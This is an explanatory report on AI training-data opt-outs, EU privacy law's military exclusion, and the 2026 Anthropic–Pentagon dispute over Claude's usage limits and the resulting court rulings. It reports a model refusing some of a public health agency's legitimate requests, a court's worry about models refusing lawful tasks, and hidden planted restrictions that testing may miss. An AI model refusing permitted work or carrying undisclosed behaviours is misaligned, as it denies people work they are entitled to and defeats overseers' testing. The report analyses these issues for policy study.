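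People who post on Telegram or X, or who are named in a news story, often have no say in whether the site opts out, because they cannot edit its robots.txt file. Even when a site does opt out, copies of its text may remain on other sites. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that had opted out, the share of documents containing passages that matched New York Times articles fell by only about a quarter, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

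Opt-outs also depend on when a site opts out and whether crawlers comply. A crawler that obeys robots.txt checks the file when it visits, so a later opt-out does not affect pages it has already saved. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, applied sites' blocks retroactively to older data, which shows that others could do the same. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) points out that compliance is voluntary, and an intelligence agency that does its own crawling has little reason to comply.

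Most opt-outs in the Czech Republic (93%) and Slovakia (86%) cover only training and still allow AI search tools and assistants to fetch the page. In the other three countries, 45% to 75% do. Training-only opt-outs don't stop the lookups that make filtering less effective, but they may suit the clinic. Its page would stay out of the weights, where an old address can remain for years, and would still be available to anyone checking whether the building is a lawful target.

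### Data protection law and the EU's military exclusion

European law gives some of these requests legal force. EU copyright rules let companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder opts out in a machine-readable way, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs. But copyright protects an author's work, not the people it describes or personal details such as a doctor's telephone number.

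Khlaaf and colleagues suggest building on data protection law, which is closer to what they want. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, subject to exceptions. A developer can honour an erasure request by deleting the person's data from future training sets, and can block a hosted model's answers about them. Erasing the data from a finished model is much harder because unlearning methods are weak, and nobody can erase it from copies of open weights that other people hold.

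The United States has no comparable federal law. California's privacy law excludes most information that people have lawfully made public, which would include many of the posts an analyst reads. Whittaker told Defense One that broader American privacy laws could greatly reduce adversaries' access to personal data. That is plausible for data that brokers sell, but less so for posts that anyone can read.

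Even in Europe, these protections largely exclude military use. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the European public must still respect opt-outs when it trains the model, even if an army is also a customer. But the Act does not govern a targeting system that the army builds with that model. The GDPR also excludes national security, so a Polish citizen can invoke it against a developer but generally not against the Polish army.

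The exclusion is a problem for the proposal to separate military models, because a model that a contractor trains only for an army would probably fall entirely outside the AI Act, including its duty to respect opt-outs. Separation could therefore remove one of the few legal limits on the text used to train military models, unless governments wrote new rules.

These laws also protect least the people most exposed to airstrikes, because most of those people live outside Europe. When a developer has no base in the EU, the GDPR mainly protects people in the EU. A doctor in Yemen whose details an American company collects may have no rights under it, and would have none against an army that found the clinic's page.

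## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Privacy and AI laws largely exclude military use, so a developer that wants to limit what an army does with its model must rely mostly on its contract. When Anthropic tried to set such limits with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the government labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

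### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. The most detailed account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on undisputed facts in the order.

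The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, under looser rules than those for the public. By January 2026, these rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision.

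The Pentagon does not seem to have considered these limits dangerous at the time. Both were in force when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

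The dispute was over legal uses that Anthropic would not allow. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select their own targets. Agencies can also buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, and it might be lawful to have a model analyse millions of these records.

In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A better model would weaken the objection about weapons but make the surveillance problem worse.

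Two incidents during the talks later became part of the government's case. In one, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any such role beyond the limits themselves, and treated the remark as an offer to be flexible. But even if Anthropic meant it that way, an officer under missile attack would not want to have to call a company for an exception.

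The other incident concerned the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an executive's question to a contractor had created doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

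The record before Lin doesn't show what the executive asked, or whether the worry was about ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to it. Neither court's account establishes what Claude did in Venezuela.

### The refusal, the ban and the war in Iran

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

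Lin considered the two threats inconsistent, because one implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the other that it is essential. They are not entirely inconsistent, since a supplier that might withhold something is more dangerous if the customer can't do without it. But that would be a reason to reduce dependence on Anthropic gradually, and it doesn't suggest that anyone feared sabotage.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

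Trump posted after midnight Iran time, and the American and Israeli attack began that morning. US Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven from the first day, although accounts differ on Claude's part in choosing targets. This use was consistent with the president's order, which gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth's announcement also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

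The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's software at the start of a war counts against the claim that officials feared imminent sabotage, since a commander who expected sabotage would not normally rely on that software. The Pentagon may have had no replacement ready, which would also explain why it was so worried about Anthropic's terms.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

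### One company, two designations

Hegseth used two laws, which have different definitions of a supply chain risk and send disputes to different courts.

| | Section 3252, which grew out of a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
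| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Each court had to decide whether to block the government's actions while it considered the case. Lin blocked them on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so on 8 April, so the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

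Anthropic says it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

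Most of the evidence about motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the main justification for the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in force for two years and that officials first mentioned a risk only after the dispute became public. The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin noted that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, even though Hegseth had offered that bargain on 24 February.

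This argument is strong, though it doesn't fully show whether the sanctions were a response to Anthropic's speech or to its refusal. Amodei's statement of 26 February both made a public criticism and rejected the contract term, so the timing of the sanctions, a day later, is consistent with either motive. The breadth of the sanctions is better evidence, because if the Pentagon was worried only about its own systems, it had no need to stop a boot supplier from using Claude for payroll.

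Lin also found that:

- Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.
- Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.
- The law gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from all business with the company.

The law also requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record did not show which measures it had considered.

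By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a secret way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company. Lin did not say that the Pentagon had to buy Claude or accept the limits, and both sides agreed that it could choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

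The 2018 law covers more conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The majority read the law to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even if the supplier has no bad motive. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A model trained to refuse some lawful military task could deny its function just when a commander needed it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

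Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch and could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a reasonable reply to the kill switch claim, but cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it, and the old version behaves as before in the meantime.

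Tests might miss a hidden restriction. If a model refused one lawful request in 10,000, a test of 5,000 typical requests would have only about a 39% chance of triggering the refusal. As the research on backdoors showed, no known method reliably exposes every planted behaviour. The government's worry about undisclosed restrictions is technically sound, but it applies to every developer. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a description that also fits OpenAI's and Google's models.

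By announcing what it won't support, Anthropic has shown that it is willing to restrict its product, which makes further, unannounced restrictions somewhat more likely. But its openness is also evidence against a plan to sabotage the Pentagon, because a company with such a plan would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing.

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Lin had instead considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic had argued for regulation for years without being punished. That supports the majority's point but doesn't show how officials reacted to the criticism in February.

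The majority's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the government's argument in San Francisco. If the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, accepting the term should have solved the problem, but it would not have done so if Anthropic could still have altered Claude in secret.

The majority was also less demanding about procedure. Anthropic received the Pentagon's supporting materials on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The judges held that this made any failure to hear the company earlier harmless. In their view, Hegseth also did not have to examine each contractor's use of Claude separately, because he could reasonably prefer "a clean break".

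Henderson objected to the majority's reading of "manipulate". The word appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. She concluded that "manipulate" covers deceptive, subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

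Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security. On the majority's reading, a company that openly sold the Pentagon a drone with a built-in altitude limit might be "manipulating" the drone to deny a function. The majority might answer that the secretary must still find a national security risk, but courts rarely question such findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats.

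### Appeals since September

The rulings do not formally contradict each other on the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. In practice, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November.

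Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few requests for rehearing by the full court. The open conflict with Lin over free speech improves Anthropic's chances somewhat. The government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

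### Uses that the limits would have allowed

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could have used Claude for most targeting work that involves public text. Suppose an analyst has Claude read a million Telegram accounts from an occupied town, link those that belong to the same person and list 900 probable fighters. An officer then approves strikes on some of them. The surveillance limit does not apply because the people are not Americans, and the weapons are not autonomous because an officer approved the strikes. Anthropic's policy expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

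The limits would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab either. They were still part of Anthropic's policy when the United States attacked Iran, and people approved the targets.

The limit on autonomous weapons also depends on what counts as a human decision. If five officers split 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have about seven minutes for each target. An officer who approves whatever the software suggests has formally made a decision, and the published description of the limit does not specify how much thought a decision requires.

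Amodei's argument about surveillance applies to foreigners as well. AI makes it easy to study everyone in a town in Ohio or Yemen, and American law protects people in Yemen much less. A company could choose to restrict only surveillance of Americans because the US military's legitimate work includes spying on foreign forces, and because domestic surveillance threatens the elections and courts that are supposed to control the military. But that limit doesn't protect people who live where the strikes happen.

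The surveillance limit could still have affected some work with foreign posts. Bulk collection from a foreign town will include messages from relatives and journalists in the United States. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon could probably have dealt with this by filtering out American accounts, though software often can't identify who is American.

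### Terms at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic's competitors had been relaxing their rules. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Google's 2018 AI principles, adopted after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems in February 2026.

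OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement permits use for all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In the contract language OpenAI published, the weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it would cover less if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI later added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

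In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical protections as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer, and the criticism may be too harsh. OpenAI said it would run its own safety software and keep cleared employees involved, which could give it more practical influence than Anthropic had. But it had also agreed to allow lawful uses in general, so it is unclear what those employees could do if they objected to a lawful use.

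Google's terms for classified work probably include similar permission, because Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services and Google was among the eight companies whose deals the Pentagon announced in May. None of these companies' known terms would stop a military user from searching foreigners' public posts for targets that a person then approves. Some of their employees wanted firmer limits, and a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

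### What a developer can see on a classified network

Claude Gov's weights are private, but Anthropic could not monitor and ban the Pentagon as it could an ordinary customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the differences using evidence that Anthropic supplied.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's view of use | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens | Cannot see prompts or how the Pentagon uses the model |
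| Automatic monitoring | Can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic controls the service | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
| Usage policy | Monitoring, refusals and bans back it up | A contractual promise only |

Anthropic had an interest in presenting itself as powerless, because the government accused it of having too much control. But the Pentagon, which runs these systems, offered no evidence against Anthropic's description, and it would have had strong reason to correct a false one.

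Anthropic could therefore have kept both limits in its contract without ever knowing whether the military respected them. It would have depended on contractors, leaks or news reports to find out, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Even asking a contractor can hurt a supplier, as the argument over Venezuela showed. A supplier that expects to lose business for asking how the military used its product will probably stop asking.

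A developer has more influence before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain tasks, but these refusals are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A model given only a set of photographs also can't determine whether an analyst or an autonomous drone will use its answer.

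The developer can also refuse to supply the next version. This takes time to have an effect, and the military keeps a working model, but models become outdated quickly enough for the threat to matter.

A better arrangement might let an inspector general, or another official with clearance, check a sample of the logs against the contract. The developer would learn only whether the military had kept to the terms. This would give the limits some force without putting a company in the chain of command, although the government would still be checking itself.

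### Who should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is unelected. If every supplier set its own conditions, an officer planning an operation might have to reconcile the moral views of a dozen companies, some of which could change their minds during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

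The argument is stronger when there are few suppliers. If a country has only one company that can build a certain system, it can't simply switch suppliers, so that company's terms become a kind of national policy. Hegseth said the Pentagon was not in this situation because it "had many other vendors to choose from".

The best argument for Anthropic is that elected officials' control of the military does not extend to everyone who might sell to it. A manufacturer may refuse to certify a bridge for heavier lorries even if driving them over it is legal. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it was well placed to judge how the model fails, and a use can be legal even if the software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

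The bridge comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic's objection there was partly technical, but mostly about what a government should be able to do to its own citizens. Engineers have no special authority on that question, but they don't need any to decline the work. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties organisations that have fought mass surveillance in court, supported Anthropic in Washington, as did groups of retired officers and former national security officials.

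The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a convincing reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat, because a company has little freedom to decline government business if it is penalized for doing so. The government can reply that Claude might reach its systems inside a contractor's product. That risk would justify keeping Claude out of those products, which is roughly what the surviving designation does, but not banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

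Congress could settle the underlying question by passing its own limits on autonomous weapons and on the analysis of Americans' data. Those limits would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's terms lack and would bind every supplier, including any that replaced Anthropic. But a law to protect Americans from surveillance would probably still let the Pentagon search foreigners' posts for targets.
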